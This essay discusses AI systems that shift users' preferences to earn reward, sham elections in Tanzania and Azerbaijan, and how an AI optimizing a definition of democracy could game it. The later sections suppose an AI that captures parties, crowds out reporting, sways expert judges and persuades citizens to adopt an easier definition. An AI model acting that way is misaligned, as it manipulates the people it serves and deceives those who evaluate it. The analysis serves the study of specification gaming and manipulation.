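An AI system trained to satisfy people may do so more easily by changing what they want than by providing it. A Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule becomes 𝒯(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action *a* turns state *s* and mind θ into s′ and θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R<sub>θ</sub>, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.

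In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob in his original state scores doing nothing at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. The first exposure turns him into a believer, who scores further exposure at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Over three steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose scores count | AI always shows the theories | AI always does nothing |
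|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the moment of each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob's at the start, for all three steps | −300 | 30 |
| Bob's at the end, for all three steps | 300 | 30 |

If Bob scores each step, influencing him raises the system's score in any run of more than two steps. If he scores everything at the end, it does so even in a one-step run. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time resemble the first row of the table. The last row resembles one reading of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers. Both comparisons rest on simplifications. The examples are small and assume complete knowledge of the person's reward functions, so they show that the incentive can arise but not how often real systems act on it.

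Using the original Bob's scores gives the right answer here, but it has the same drawback as holding Ana to her first list. If Bob is already a believer when the AI first meets him, the AI will keep him one. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step would score −10 by his new standards.

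A cleverer formula cannot settle the matter from the numbers alone either. The paper repeats Bob's example with different names but the same numbers and transitions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudge at first, then feels energetic and wants more. Many people who object to what happens to Bob will approve of what happens to Diana, but a formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. The cases differ in how the new wants arose and whether those wants deserve trust, which are the kinds of facts Elster and Khader ask about.

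Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their own cautious proposal, ParetoUD, permits a course of action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. It then excludes any permitted course if the person would rate another permitted course higher in some state of mind and lower in none. The rule protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch. It would also stop an AI from encouraging the women in Andhra Pradesh to demand clean water if, in their resigned state, they would have preferred to be left alone.

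In the successor paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) call ParetoUD so conservative that it would often recommend inaction. They think AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They accept that measuring how well preferences are satisfied can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that changes what they want so that they comply. They would let a system pursue its estimate of a person's well-being only within limits on how it may change that person.

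One limit, inner coherence, restricts conflict between layers of preference, from passing urges to lasting values. If D<sub>t</sub> measures the conflict at time *t*, the discounted total Σ γ<sup>t</sup>D<sub>t</sub> must stay below a set tolerance, where γ gives less weight to later conflict. Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with the course of events, judging by the preferences she has at the end.

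Neither limit would protect the slave. After successful conditioning, his wishes no longer conflict with one another, and he ends up endorsing what happened, as Bob does once he is a believer. Any protection would have to come from Kanwal and Tran's other requirements, that people's beliefs stay grounded in evidence and that the system's influence be limited to prevent manipulation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves from one user to a population, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions, social networks and differences between people. At that scale, comparing a person with her neighbours may no longer reveal the system's influence, because the system may have changed them too.

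## How sham elections work and whom they are for

A ruler who can't make voters want him can still stop their votes from removing him. In a *sham election*, polling stations open, people mark ballots and an official reads out a result, but the ruler would have stayed however people voted. The result alone doesn't show that the election was a sham, because a popular ruler might also have won an honest vote. As in Locke's locked room, the test is what would have happened if people had chosen otherwise.

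### Five stages

Suppose a country has 100 voters, 60 of whom prefer a challenger to the president. Interfering at any one of five stages is enough to keep the president in office.

| Stage | What stays in place | What the president's people do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stand | Four names on the ballot | Officials reject the challenger's papers over a missing signature. Half her supporters stay at home and the rest split evenly among three minor candidates | President 40, the others 10 each |
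| Who may speak | The challenger is on the ballot and holds rallies | Broadcasters ignore her, and 15 of her likely voters hear only the president and choose him | 55 to 45 |
| Who votes | Every adult has the right to vote | Her strongholds get too few polling stations, and 25 of her supporters give up queuing | 40 to 35 |
| Who counts | Clerks count in a public hall | They move 11 ballots from her pile to his | 51 to 49 |
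| Who certifies | A commission hears complaints | It annuls the vote in districts that she won by 25 to 4 | 36 to 35 |

Interfering before the vote leaves less to hide. Once officials have barred the challenger, clerks can count every ballot honestly in front of foreign observers. Tampering with the count requires clerks who will commit a crime and keep quiet about it. Early interference is also easier to defend, since honest democracies require candidates to collect signatures too. An observer therefore learns little from reading the rules, and has to find out whether officials would reject the president's papers for the mistake that disqualified his challenger, and whether a court he doesn't control can overrule them.

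### Show elections and electoral autocracies

A *show election* has no rival who could win, as in Soviet elections that offered a single candidate. In an *electoral autocracy*, rival parties campaign and win seats, but the government's hold on broadcasters, money and electoral law puts them at a disadvantage. According to Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), most elections in party-led dictatorships before the 1990s gave voters no alternative. Since the end of the Cold War, about two-thirds of elections under authoritarian rule have allowed some opposition.

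An electoral autocracy raises the support a challenger needs to win, while a show election makes winning impossible. In an honest race between two candidates, she needs 51 of the 100 voters. If hostile broadcasters turn 15 of her supporters against her, she needs to start with 66, which is hard but possible, so the president has to worry about losing. If officials have struck her off the ballot, she cannot win even if all 100 voters prefer her. A show election is therefore a complete counterfeit of popular control, and an electoral autocracy is a partial one. Researchers place the boundary between them at different points, and a government can move from one to the other without changing the constitution.

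### Tanzania in 2025

Tanzania has held multiparty elections since 1995. President Samia Suluhu Hassan took office in 2021, when her predecessor died, and at first relaxed the restrictions on rallies and the press. She stood for election on 29 October 2025. The African Union (2025), which had 72 observers in the country, described failures at every stage in its preliminary statement.

Seventeen people ran for president, and the observers thought the nomination fee of about $400 affordable, but the strongest rivals were missing. The main opposition party, CHADEMA, refused to sign the electoral code of conduct and boycotted the vote, citing the government's failure to carry out reforms. Its chairman, Tundu Lissu, faced treason charges, and the High Court banned the party from all political activity. Officials also disqualified Luhaga Mpina, the candidate of the opposition party ACT-Wazalendo,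 for failing to meet the nomination rules. CHADEMA chose to boycott, but it didn't choose the ban or the treason charges, and Mpina had wanted to run.

Citizen Digital's *SADC poll observers term Tanzania elections flawed, voters denied democratic will* reports that observers from the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc, interviewed people who said public broadcasters and newspapers favoured the ruling party, CCM, during the campaign. They also said that numerous outlets had lost their registration and that private outlets censored themselves for fear of losing their licences. At about 11 a.m. on election day the internet went down across Tanzania, and it was still down when the African Union's mission left five days later.

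The electoral commission put turnout at 87% of the more than 37.6 million registered voters, or almost 33 million people, but the African Union's observers saw low turnout at every polling station where they watched the voting. Most of the 28 stations they saw open had no queue. The 352 stations they visited were not a random sample, and violence kept them from finishing in some places, so they couldn't give a true figure. At some stations, officials gave people several ballots each in front of the observers, without checking them against the register, so ballots could outnumber voters. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reported that SADC's mission saw ballots in orderly stacks inside the boxes.

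Most of the ballot stuffing that African Union observers noted took place at stations with only a presidential ballot box, where no party seemed to have agents watching. Some counts did not tally, and officials asked several observers to leave before counting ended.

Tanzania's president appoints every member of the electoral commission, and the constitution bars court challenges to presidential results. The commission declared her the winner with 97.66% of the vote. On 3 November, the day of her inauguration, SADC's observers said that voters in most areas had been unable to "express their democratic will", as AFP's *SADC says Tanzania voting did not meet bloc's principles for democratic elections* (2025) reported. The chairperson of the African Union's secretariat had already congratulated her. Four days after he did so, the African Union's observers concluded that the election had not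 met the union's standards. Verfassungsblog's *Tanzania and the African Union's Blind Spots on Democratic Backsliding* (2025) criticises this contradiction.

Protests had broken out on election day, and the BBC later verified several videos of police shooting towards demonstrators. In April 2026 a commission of inquiry reported 518 deaths, 197 of them from gunshots, according to MyJoyOnline's *More than 500 people killed in Tanzania election violence, inquiry finds*. Its chairman said the number might be too low, and DW (2026) reported that opposition and religious groups put it in the thousands. Human Rights Watch objects in *Missed Opportunity on Tanzania Election Violence* (2026) that the inquiry did not properly assess whether the security forces had acted lawfully, and that the government had withheld the full report. A year after the vote, families were still looking for answers, according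 to allAfrica's *Tanzania* (2026). Like the electoral commission, the inquiry was weakened because the government had chosen the people who would judge it.

### Azerbaijan's early results

An election commission that has the result ready before anyone votes doesn't need to interfere at any other stage. This seemed to have happened in Azerbaijan in 2013. On 8 October, the day before the presidential election, the Central Election Commission's phone app showed 72.76% for President Ilham Aliyev and 7.4% for the opposition's Jamil Hasanli. Meydan TV, an online channel critical of the government, announced in its report *Urgent* that the election was rigged. Newspapers abroad took up the story. In The Independent, Luhn (2013) presented the figures as the result in *Azerbaijan releases election results… before the polls even open*.

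The report is only partly right. Aslanov (2013), in *App-Gate and Azerbaijan's Presidential Election*, explains that the figures covered a single constituency, where they gave Aliyev 11,337 votes. The official national result was different, with 84.55% for Aliyev and 5.53% for Hasanli. The company behind the app said it had run a test with the real candidates' names and with numbers from earlier elections and surveys. A news portal that defended this account noted that the precincts and voters in the app did not match the real constituency's, as one would expect of dummy data. The developer's first explanation was less convincing. He told Meydan TV that the information was old, and the channel asked why it then included Hasanli. Access Now, a digital rights group, thought a test run or a bug could have been the cause.

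The app therefore doesn't prove that anyone had fixed the national result. Voters' own accounts are less striking than a leaked result, but they are better evidence of fraud because the government couldn't dismiss them as a software test. In *Azerbaijanis Vote, Again and Again*, a woman describes finding another person's signature beside her name at the polling station. The staff suggested that she vote in somebody else's name, and she complained to the commission.

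### The ruler's trade-off

Many rulers with this much control still pay for a campaign, though they could simply announce that they had won 99%. The political scientist Masaaki Higashijima explains why in *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* (2022). A big win that people find credible discourages rivals, and the returns from each district show the ruler where he is popular. Heavy fraud destroys these benefits, but if the election is too transparent, the ruler will find it hard to win big and may even lose.

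Suppose a ruler claims 90% of the vote. If everyone knows that his officials could have added at most 5 percentage points, his real share is at least 85%, and a rival is less likely to challenge him. If they could have added 50, his real share may be as low as 40%, and the rival has reason to hope. The ruler may not know his real share either, because local officials who want to please him add votes that he never ordered. A regime can also control an election too little. In 1990 Myanmar's generals let the opposition compete, lost in a landslide, and then refused to honour the result.

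According to Higashijima, rulers who can win support by handing out economic benefits have less need for blatant fraud or biased electoral rules. Rulers who misjudge how much to manipulate elections may face protests, a coup or defeat. He tests this by using data from autocratic elections around the world and by comparing Kazakhstan, where elections helped to consolidate authoritarian rule, with Kyrgyzstan, where they undermined it. When he first visited both countries in 2008, he found that Kazakhs often spoke well of their president, while Kyrgyz citizens mostly complained about their leaders.

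If he is right, a fairly clean election is weaker evidence of democracy than it looks. A ruler may allow one because he is sure to win, and nobody learns whether he would have left if he had lost. Tanzania fits the other half of the argument, since deadly unrest accompanied a result of almost 98% for the president. But people there were also protesting against the exclusion of candidates, and the president stayed in office.

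### Whom a sham deceives

Unlike a wireheader, who tampers with her own signal, a ruler who stages a sham election tampers with a signal that other people rely on, so it matters whether any of them believe it.

The Tanzanian figures can't have persuaded many people. ZimLive, a Zimbabwean news site, reported that many Tanzanians ridiculed them, and anyone who had passed an empty polling station had reason to. A win with 62% of the vote would have been more believable, so the figures fit poorly with the view that a ruler holds a sham election to make citizens believe they chose him.

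In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen argued that a ruler does not need to be believed. She studied the cult of Hafez al-Assad in Syria, whose official praise included the claim that he was the country's "premier pharmacist". Syrians didn't believe this, but they acted in public as if they did, and could see one another doing so. The absurdity of the claim made Assad's power clear, because people repeating a plausible claim might simply have believed it.

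Governments often cheat openly in elections, and far more than winning requires. *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections* (2013), by Alberto Simpser, argues that they do so to influence how people behave after the election, as well as to win it. An overwhelming and blatantly dishonest victory shows officials, businesses and opponents how much the government can get away with, and they act accordingly.

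On the first view, a ruler should cheat quietly and win by a believable margin. On the view that Wedeen and Simpser share, he can cheat openly and win by an absurd one. Tanzania offers some evidence for each. Officials handed out extra ballots in front of foreigners, and the president did not need 98% of the vote to beat sixteen minor candidates. But officials also sent observers out of the counts, the internet went down, and the president insisted that the election had been fair and transparent. Wedeen could treat that claim as part of the display, because the president's subordinates then have to repeat it. The shutdown may have served to keep protesters from organising. Removing the observers is harder to explain as display, since it left fewer people to see the cheating. The government may have wanted different things from different people, such as obedience from officials at home and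 recognition from governments abroad.

Even a sham election meant to display power depends on people believing that the ruler is strong, though they needn't believe that voters consent. The belief in the ruler's strength can also be false. If clerks stuff the ballot boxes because each fears being the only one who doesn't, a ruler with little support can report the same 98% of the vote as a secure one. The result is then a counterfeit of power, which lasts as long as everyone expects everyone else to obey.

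The ruler may not care about democracy at all, in which case he is more like a forger than a rat pressing a lever. He is closer to the rat if he takes his officials' inflated vote counts as proof that the people love him. The rat analogy also fits a foreign ministry that wants to spread democracy but judges its success by the number of elections held.

### How democratic people think their countries are

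Surveys might show how many people are deceived. For the Democracy Perception Index 2026, the polling company Nira Data interviewed more than 94,000 people in 98 countries. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2026), the index rates countries on eight questions, on topics such as elections, free speech, the rule of law and peaceful transitions of power. Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland got the highest scores from their own citizens, and China, Oman and Vietnam also scored high. Slovakia, Yemen, Paraguay, Ukraine and Cameroon got the lowest scores.

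Experts see these countries differently. *Democracy Report 2026* (Good God et al., 2026) uses data from V-Dem, a project that collects the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. V-Dem's lowest category, *closed autocracy*, is for countries without multiparty elections for the government or parliament. China and Vietnam, ruled by communist parties, and Oman, ruled by a sultan, all fit that description. Slovakia holds competitive elections that have repeatedly changed its government, yet its citizens' judgments place it beside Yemen, a country in civil war.

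The report cautions that the survey measures perceptions, and that people in countries with restricted media may be repeating what the state tells them. If so, they are deceived, but sham elections can't be the main cause in China, where citizens don't vote for national leaders. The high scores in China, Oman and Vietnam came especially from respondents' views of the rule of law, civic education and peaceful transitions of power. Omanis who report a peaceful transition may even be right, because when the Sultan died in 2020, his cousin succeeded him peacefully. Voters had no part in the succession, but such answers still raise the country's score for democracy.

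People also mean different things by "democracy". When asked for its main purpose, respondents most often chose improving living standards and well-being in 62% of the countries, and freely electing the government in only 10%. Someone who thinks of democracy as government that makes people better off can call China democratic without having any false beliefs about how its leaders get their jobs.

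Fear may explain some of the praise, and on Wedeen's account, a favourable answer to a pollster could be another way of acting as if. But fear doesn't produce high scores everywhere. Cameroonians gave their country one of the five lowest scores, though no election there has ever removed a president. Low scores are ambiguous too. Slovaks may be reporting real faults, or judging their government by a standard that people elsewhere no longer expect theirs to meet.

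We therefore can't use the gap between citizens' and experts' ratings to estimate how many people a sham has fooled. But the gap does show the problem with making citizens' ratings the official measure of democracy. A government could raise its score by controlling the news, while one that let journalists expose its failings might see its score fall.

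## Thin and thick conceptions of democracy as targets for AI optimization

If citizens' own ratings are a poor measure of democracy, someone who wants an AI system to promote democracy has to give it a definition based on institutions. Political theorists disagree on the definition. A *thin* conception requires only certain procedures, chiefly competitive elections. A *thick* one also requires rights, equality, participation or public deliberation. One way to compare them as targets is to ask how a capable system that pursued only the wording of each definition could most easily satisfy it.

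### Competitive elections

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the best-known thin conception in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), where he defined democracy as a method of choosing rulers in which politicians compete for votes and the winners govern. He denied that there is a common good on which all reasonable people would agree, and he thought politicians largely manufacture what passes for the will of the people. He therefore saw little sense in defining democracy as government that carries out that will.

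The philosopher Karl Popper valued democracy as the only system in which citizens can get rid of a government without bloodshed. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, a chapter from 1999, defends the thin conception on this ground, and begins with a model that leaves out the voters. The parties toss a coin to decide who governs. The winner takes office and a share *x* of whatever there is to divide, and the loser takes the rest and waits. Let *e* be the incumbent's chance of winning the next toss, V the value of carrying on under the rules, and R the value of fighting instead. Both sides keep to the rules if

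x + V<sub>W</sub>(e, x) > R<sub>W</sub> for the winner, and (1 − x) + V<sub>L</sub>(1 − e, x) > R<sub>L</sub> for the loser.

Suppose the winner of an election gets 70 units each term and the loser 30, and both value each term at nine-tenths of the one before. If a fair coin decides who wins each later term, the loser gets 30 now and expects 50 in every later term, which is worth 480 in total. Suppose also that a civil war would permanently destroy a quarter of the 100 units available each term, and that each side would have an even chance of taking all the rest. Fighting is then worth 375, so the loser does better to wait for the next toss. This holds even if the coin heavily favors incumbents. If they win 95 tosses in 100, waiting is still worth about 395, and rebelling becomes the better choice only when their chance of winning rises above roughly 97%.

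Przeworski points out that rulers chosen by a coin toss have no reason to please anybody, since their conduct doesn't affect their chances. He uses the example to show that the prospect of taking turns can keep the peace on its own. But if it can, an AI system told to secure peaceful changes of government could do so with a lottery. Voting adds information. From the result, losers learn roughly how many people they would face in a fight, and winners learn how much resistance to expect if they take too much or cancel the next election. Dictators need secret police to find this out. Przeworski concludes that democracy would be worth defending even if nobody could improve it.

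An AI system told to bring about competitive elections can't replace the vote with a coin toss, but it has another easy solution. It first makes sure that two parties will both pass whatever laws it drafts. The parties, which have different names, donors and slogans, then campaign hard, an honest commission counts the votes, and the loser leaves office. Either party may win, but the result only decides who holds which office. This literally satisfies Schumpeter's definition of democracy, and an audit of the ballots would find nothing wrong. Spain came close to this in the late nineteenth century, when Conservatives and Liberals agreed to take turns in government and officials rigged the elections to match. The AI system wouldn't need to rig the elections, because either party would pass its laws.

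Przeworski also gives a stronger definition in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, where he says a regime is democratic if and only if people are free to choose and remove governments. The word "free" might rule out the case of the two obedient parties, but someone would have to judge whether voters could have elected a third party that refused the drafts.

Political scientists have tried to avoid such judgments by waiting for a government to lose an election before they call a country democratic. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, describe a measure by Przeworski and others that requires an elected legislature, an elected executive, more than one party, and a change of government after the incumbents lose. The last rule sensibly tests whether rulers would leave, but it can't determine whether a country is a democracy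 if a popular party has never lost there. It is also easy to satisfy if the ruling party lends the government to a friendly rival for a term. Przeworski found that democracies lasted longest when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. A system that optimized for that rate could rotate prime ministers every four years without making anyone's hold on power less secure.

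### Rights, participation and public reasons

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, reserved the word "democracy" for an ideal in which government responds fully to all its citizens as equals. In *Polyarchy* (1971), he called the real systems that come closest to this ideal *polyarchies*. A polyarchy needs elected officials, fair elections and a broad right to vote, but also freedom of expression, independent sources of information, and freedom to form parties and other associations. Dahl included these rights because voters can't make a government respond to them if they can't find out what it does or organise against it. His conception falls between the thin and the thick, since it adds rights to Schumpeter's elections but does not require citizens to participate heavily in politics or the country to be just.

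These rights make the arrangement with the two parties harder to sustain. A newspaper could report that both parties pass laws they didn't write, and angry citizens could found a third party. The system could respond without banning anything, by offering the best reporters and organisers better jobs and publishing so many other stories that few people noticed the one about the laws. Every freedom on Dahl's list would still exist, but hardly anyone would use it effectively. This would take more resources than managing two parties and be more likely to go wrong, which is a real advantage of Dahl's conception as a target.

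Benjamin Barber thought that elections, even with these freedoms, leave citizens as spectators. In *Strong Democracy* (1984) he argued that people should govern themselves in at least some public matters at least some of the time, because they learn to think as citizens by taking part. His proposals included neighbourhood assemblies and national referendums. The easiest way to satisfy a target based on participation is to fill the assemblies and give them little to decide. Residents could meet every week to choose the colour of park benches, and vote every month in referendums on questions the system has already found to be harmless. If the target is the number of votes held or people attending, the system can meet it by calling more meetings.

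A measure of democracy is harder to game when it counts better things. V-Dem (2026) includes in its measure of participation whether officials consult civil society organisations and how much power local governments have. It also separates referendums that citizens initiate from those that come from above, so an observer can tell whether a ruler chose the question in every referendum.

Deliberative democrats, such as Joshua Cohen and Jürgen Habermas, care more about how people reach a decision than about how many take part. They hold that citizens should decide by giving one another reasons, as free and equal people. In their view, a majority that merely outnumbers its opponents has given them no reason to accept the result. Przeworski objects that discussion may harden opposing views. If people still disagree after giving their reasons, some of them have to obey against their own judgment,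 and in his view only a vote can authorise that.

V-Dem's experts judge public deliberation by asking, among other things, whether political leaders justify their positions with reasons, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments. An AI system could meet these criteria after it had already made a decision, by publishing a long justification that courteously answered every objection without changing the decision. A careful justification used to be some evidence that people had thought about a decision, because it took them weeks to write. It is much weaker evidence when a language model can write it in minutes. The same model could also moderate the discussion or stand in for some participants.

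A deliberative democrat can exclude empty discussion by requiring that participants be informed and equal, and that what they say affect the outcome. Somebody then has to decide what "informed" and "equal" mean. If informed citizens are those who pass a quiz, an AI system can coach them on the answers or choose questions that make its own proposals look good. If equality means equal speaking time, a minister and a cleaner count as equals when each gets five minutes, even though the minister's staff wrote the proposal. Assessment by a panel of political scientists could be more sensible than a quiz or a stopwatch, but the system would then have an incentive to influence the panel and, more generally, to optimise for its evaluators' approval.

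A thin target therefore tends to fail visibly. Anyone can see that the parties keep passing the same laws, and can argue that the definition was too modest. A thick target excludes more of these empty arrangements, but it gives the system a reason to manipulate the people who judge whether its conditions are met, which ordinary citizens will find harder to detect. So the added conditions make a target safer only if the system can't easily deceive or influence those judges. They also protect less if a high score on one condition can offset a failure on another.

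### Combining several conditions

V-Dem doesn't choose a single definition. It publishes electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian indices, and builds the other four on the electoral one. The electoral democracy index follows Dahl closely. According to the QoG Institute's *Electoral democracy index*, which reproduces V-Dem's wording, its core value is "making rulers responsive to citizens". It has five components, each scored from 0 to 1:

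- *O*, whether the people in office are elected
- *S*, the share of citizens with the right to vote
- *C*, how clean elections are
- *F*, freedom of association
- *E*, freedom of expression and alternative sources of information

Knutsen and colleagues describe the first two as objective. The other three combine experts' ratings on more specific questions, such as vote buying and harassment of journalists.

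The index is half a product and half a weighted average:

Index = ½(O × S × C × F × E) + ½(⅛O + ⅛S + ¼C + ¼F + ¼E)

Our World in Data's *Electoral democracy index* quotes this formula from version 13 of V-Dem's codebook. Version 16, released in March 2026, has the same five components and the same additive and multiplicative halves. Multiplying suits conditions that are all necessary, since a zero on any of them makes the product zero. Averaging lets a country offset weakness in one component with strength in another.

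The rule for combining the five components can decide which country looks more democratic. Suppose, for simplicity, that the components have equal weight. Country A is mediocre on all five. Country B has universal suffrage, elected officials, a free press and free associations, but its elections are completely fraudulent.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Component scores | 0.7 on all five | 1 on four, 0 on clean elections |
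| Average | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.17 | 0 |
| Half of each | 0.43 | 0.40 |

B scores higher than A on the average, and a reader who saw only that score would not suspect the fraud. The product gives B the same score as a country that fails on everything, and it gives A a very low score because A's five moderate weaknesses compound. The mixture puts A slightly ahead. A still gets 0.43 with V-Dem's actual weights, but B falls to 0.375 because clean elections count for more than a fifth of the average.

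Under the actual weights, some failures also lower the score less than others. Suppose B cleans up its elections but a hereditary council holds all the real offices, so its zero is now for elected officials. Because that component has a weight of only one-eighth, B's score rises to 0.44, just above A's. Such extreme combinations are unlikely in practice, since a country with powerless elections will usually have other faults too, but a system rewarded for the index would have an incentive to look for them.

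The mixture also affects what the system would do first. A country might score 0.5 on four components and 0 on clean elections, again with equal weights. Raising freedom of expression from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.010 to the mixed score, while raising clean elections from 0 to 0.1 adds about 0.013. If the step towards clean elections takes a third more resources, the system does better to start with freedom of expression and leave the election fraud alone. In country B, where everything else is perfect, the same step towards clean elections adds 0.06. Multiplication gives a strong incentive to repair the weakest component only when the others are already high.

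Using the product alone would create a different problem. If a country scored zero on both clean elections and freedom of expression, repairing only one would not raise its score, so a system that improved the score step by step would have no incentive to repair either.

A world average for democracy also depends on how countries are weighted. According to *Global Challenges to Democracy*, V-Dem's 2023 average for liberal democracy was back at its 1998 level if every country counted equally, but at its 1985 level if countries were weighted by population, largely because of India. An AI system told to raise the unweighted average could concentrate on small states that are easy to reform, while one told to raise the weighted average might neglect people outside a few large countries.

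Even a faithful index is a poor source of rewards from one year to the next. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) warns against comparing scores from different versions of the dataset, because experts join, leave and revise their earlier ratings. A country's published score can therefore change even if conditions in the country stay the same.

### Countable facts and expert judgment

Objective indicators of democracy record facts that anyone can look up, such as whether the governing party lost the last election. Subjective indicators depend on an expert's judgment, such as whether the election was free and fair. According to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025), subjective measures are more open to bias, while objective ones may miss important things that are hard to measure. A dispute among political scientists about *democratic backsliding*,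 the weakening of democratic institutions by those in power, depends on which of these faults is worse.

According to SweDev's *V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* (2026), global democracy has fallen to levels last seen in the late 1970s, and nearly three-quarters of the world's people lived under autocratic rule at the end of 2025. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, had questioned earlier claims of this sort by looking at facts instead of ratings. They reasoned that leaders ban rivals and control broadcasters to keep power, so if leaders everywhere were undermining democracy more successfully, they should be winning more elections.

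They found no such trend. Governing parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. Leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They seriously tried to stay in office in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear rise or fall over time. The evidence on the press was mixed, since governments were jailing more journalists but fewer journalists were being killed.

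Little and Meng considered two explanations for the gap between these facts and the experts' ratings. Leaders might have switched to subtler methods that the countable indicators miss. Or the experts might have become gloomier or stricter as newspapers and academics wrote more about backsliding. The statistical model that V-Dem uses to combine ratings corrects for experts who are always harsher than their colleagues, but not for all of them becoming harsher together. Little and Meng thought the second explanation probably accounted for at least part of the gap. They argued that leaders who had become better at subtle cheating should still have won more elections.

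Knutsen and colleagues, some of whom run V-Dem, have an interest in the outcome, but their reply raises strong objections to the countable indicators. An objective measure can still be useless. Everyone would agree on whether a country's official name includes "democratic", for example, but North Korea's name includes it and the country is not a democracy. Little and Meng's evidence includes a scale of competition in legislatures whose top category covers every case where the largest party holds less than 75% of the seats. A ruling party with 74% gets the same rating as one that barely won, so a government could reach the top of the scale by letting a compliant opposition have a few more seats.

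Little and Meng averaged 12 indicators into an index, leaving out any for which they had no data. China scored a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, when the Tiananmen Square massacre took place. Its score rested on only four indicators, and its constitution had limited leaders' terms since 1982. Turkey got its highest score since 1980 in the year of a military coup. Knutsen and colleagues also found that missing data were more common for countries where V-Dem recorded a decline, so a global average could look healthy because it partly excluded those countries.

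They also tested whether the experts had become more pessimistic. A general change of mood should lower ratings across the board, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined on the electoral index, while 11 improved and more than 100 showed no significant change. Indicators of censorship, freedom of expression and the repression of civil society fell most often, and those on elections fell least often. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had revised their earlier ratings on any of the variables tested, and those who had were not systematically more pessimistic. Gorokhovskaia's *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024) disputes the suggestion that an American media echo chamber biased Freedom House's analysts.

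These results count against a crude version of the bias explanation, but they don't rule out a subtler one, in which experts share a tendency to overestimate how bad censorship is when they see news about it. Little and Meng reply to their critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that no test so far directly examines the kind of bias they proposed. They add that they intended their index only as a summary of global trends, not as a score for individual countries. This only partly answers the complaint about China, because an average of misleading scores can also be misleading.

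Their better point is that none of the critics disputes the flat trend in electoral competition. If leaders have weakened rights, why aren't they staying in power longer? Little and Meng mention that voters may punish leaders who attack democracy, so that more attempts don't produce more victories. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by using observable facts to predict experts' scores. They report backsliding on all three indices they tested, but Little and Meng note that the decline is tiny and well within the margin of error.

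Neither side has shown that anyone is deliberately gaming the numbers. China's rulers presumably did not adopt term limits in 1982 to score well on an index published four decades later. But the case shows that some countable indicators are easy to satisfy, which is worrying if a system that can read the scoring rules is trying to satisfy them. Fraud detection already faces a related problem. One method is to look for unusual patterns in the second digits of reported vote totals, because people who invent numbers tend to repeat digits. Knutsen and colleagues point out that officials who learn of the method can randomise the digits.

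Experts are harder to fool with a single trick, because they can notice one that nobody anticipated. Bribing one expert achieves little, since V-Dem usually has several for each question and its model gives less weight to those who diverge from the rest. But the model couldn't correct for a shift in all their scores at once, and a system that controlled much of what they read about a country might cause one. Outsiders would also struggle to detect this, because an expert's score doesn't record the events behind it.

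The contrast between facts and judgments is a matter of degree. In one election dataset that Little and Meng use, pairs of coders agreed on between 58% and 98% of cases, depending on the question. Facts are still easier to check than ratings. It seems best to use both kinds of measure and investigate wherever they differ, as they do for Turkey. A system that learned of this policy could try to make the two agree, but it would have to both mislead the experts and produce the right facts.

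### Letting citizens revise the definition

A designer can't foresee every way of satisfying a definition of democracy without achieving its purpose, and citizens may notice one that the designer missed. In 1900, most countries with competitive elections denied women the vote. A system built then to promote democracy as most politicians understood it would have had no reason to help the suffragettes. The philosopher W. B. Gallie, in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), used democracy as an example of an idea whose proper use involves continuing argument about its meaning. Letting a programmer permanently settle what it means for people to govern themselves would also be odd. An alternative is to tell the system to promote whatever citizens, after open debate, come to regard as democracy.

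The objection is that it may be easier for the system to change the definition than to meet it. Choosing whose definition counts is like choosing which Bob should score the conspiracy theories. If the definition at the start counts, the system never learns from later reformers such as the suffragettes. If the definition at the end counts, the system gains by persuading citizens to adopt one that is easy to satisfy. In the Democracy Perception Index survey, people in most countries already said the main purpose of democracy was to improve living standards. A system could encourage that view, make people richer, and report success without holding an election.

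A similar danger appears in one version of Przeworski's coin-toss model, where whoever wins a toss also sets the rules for the next one, including the incumbent's chance of winning and the share the winner takes. He argues that incumbents may still restrain themselves if open conflict would hurt both sides enough. But their restraint depends on the losers' ability to rebel, and in the numerical example above they could still give themselves a 95% chance of winning. The losers might pose even less of a threat to an AI system that ran the power grid and the police.

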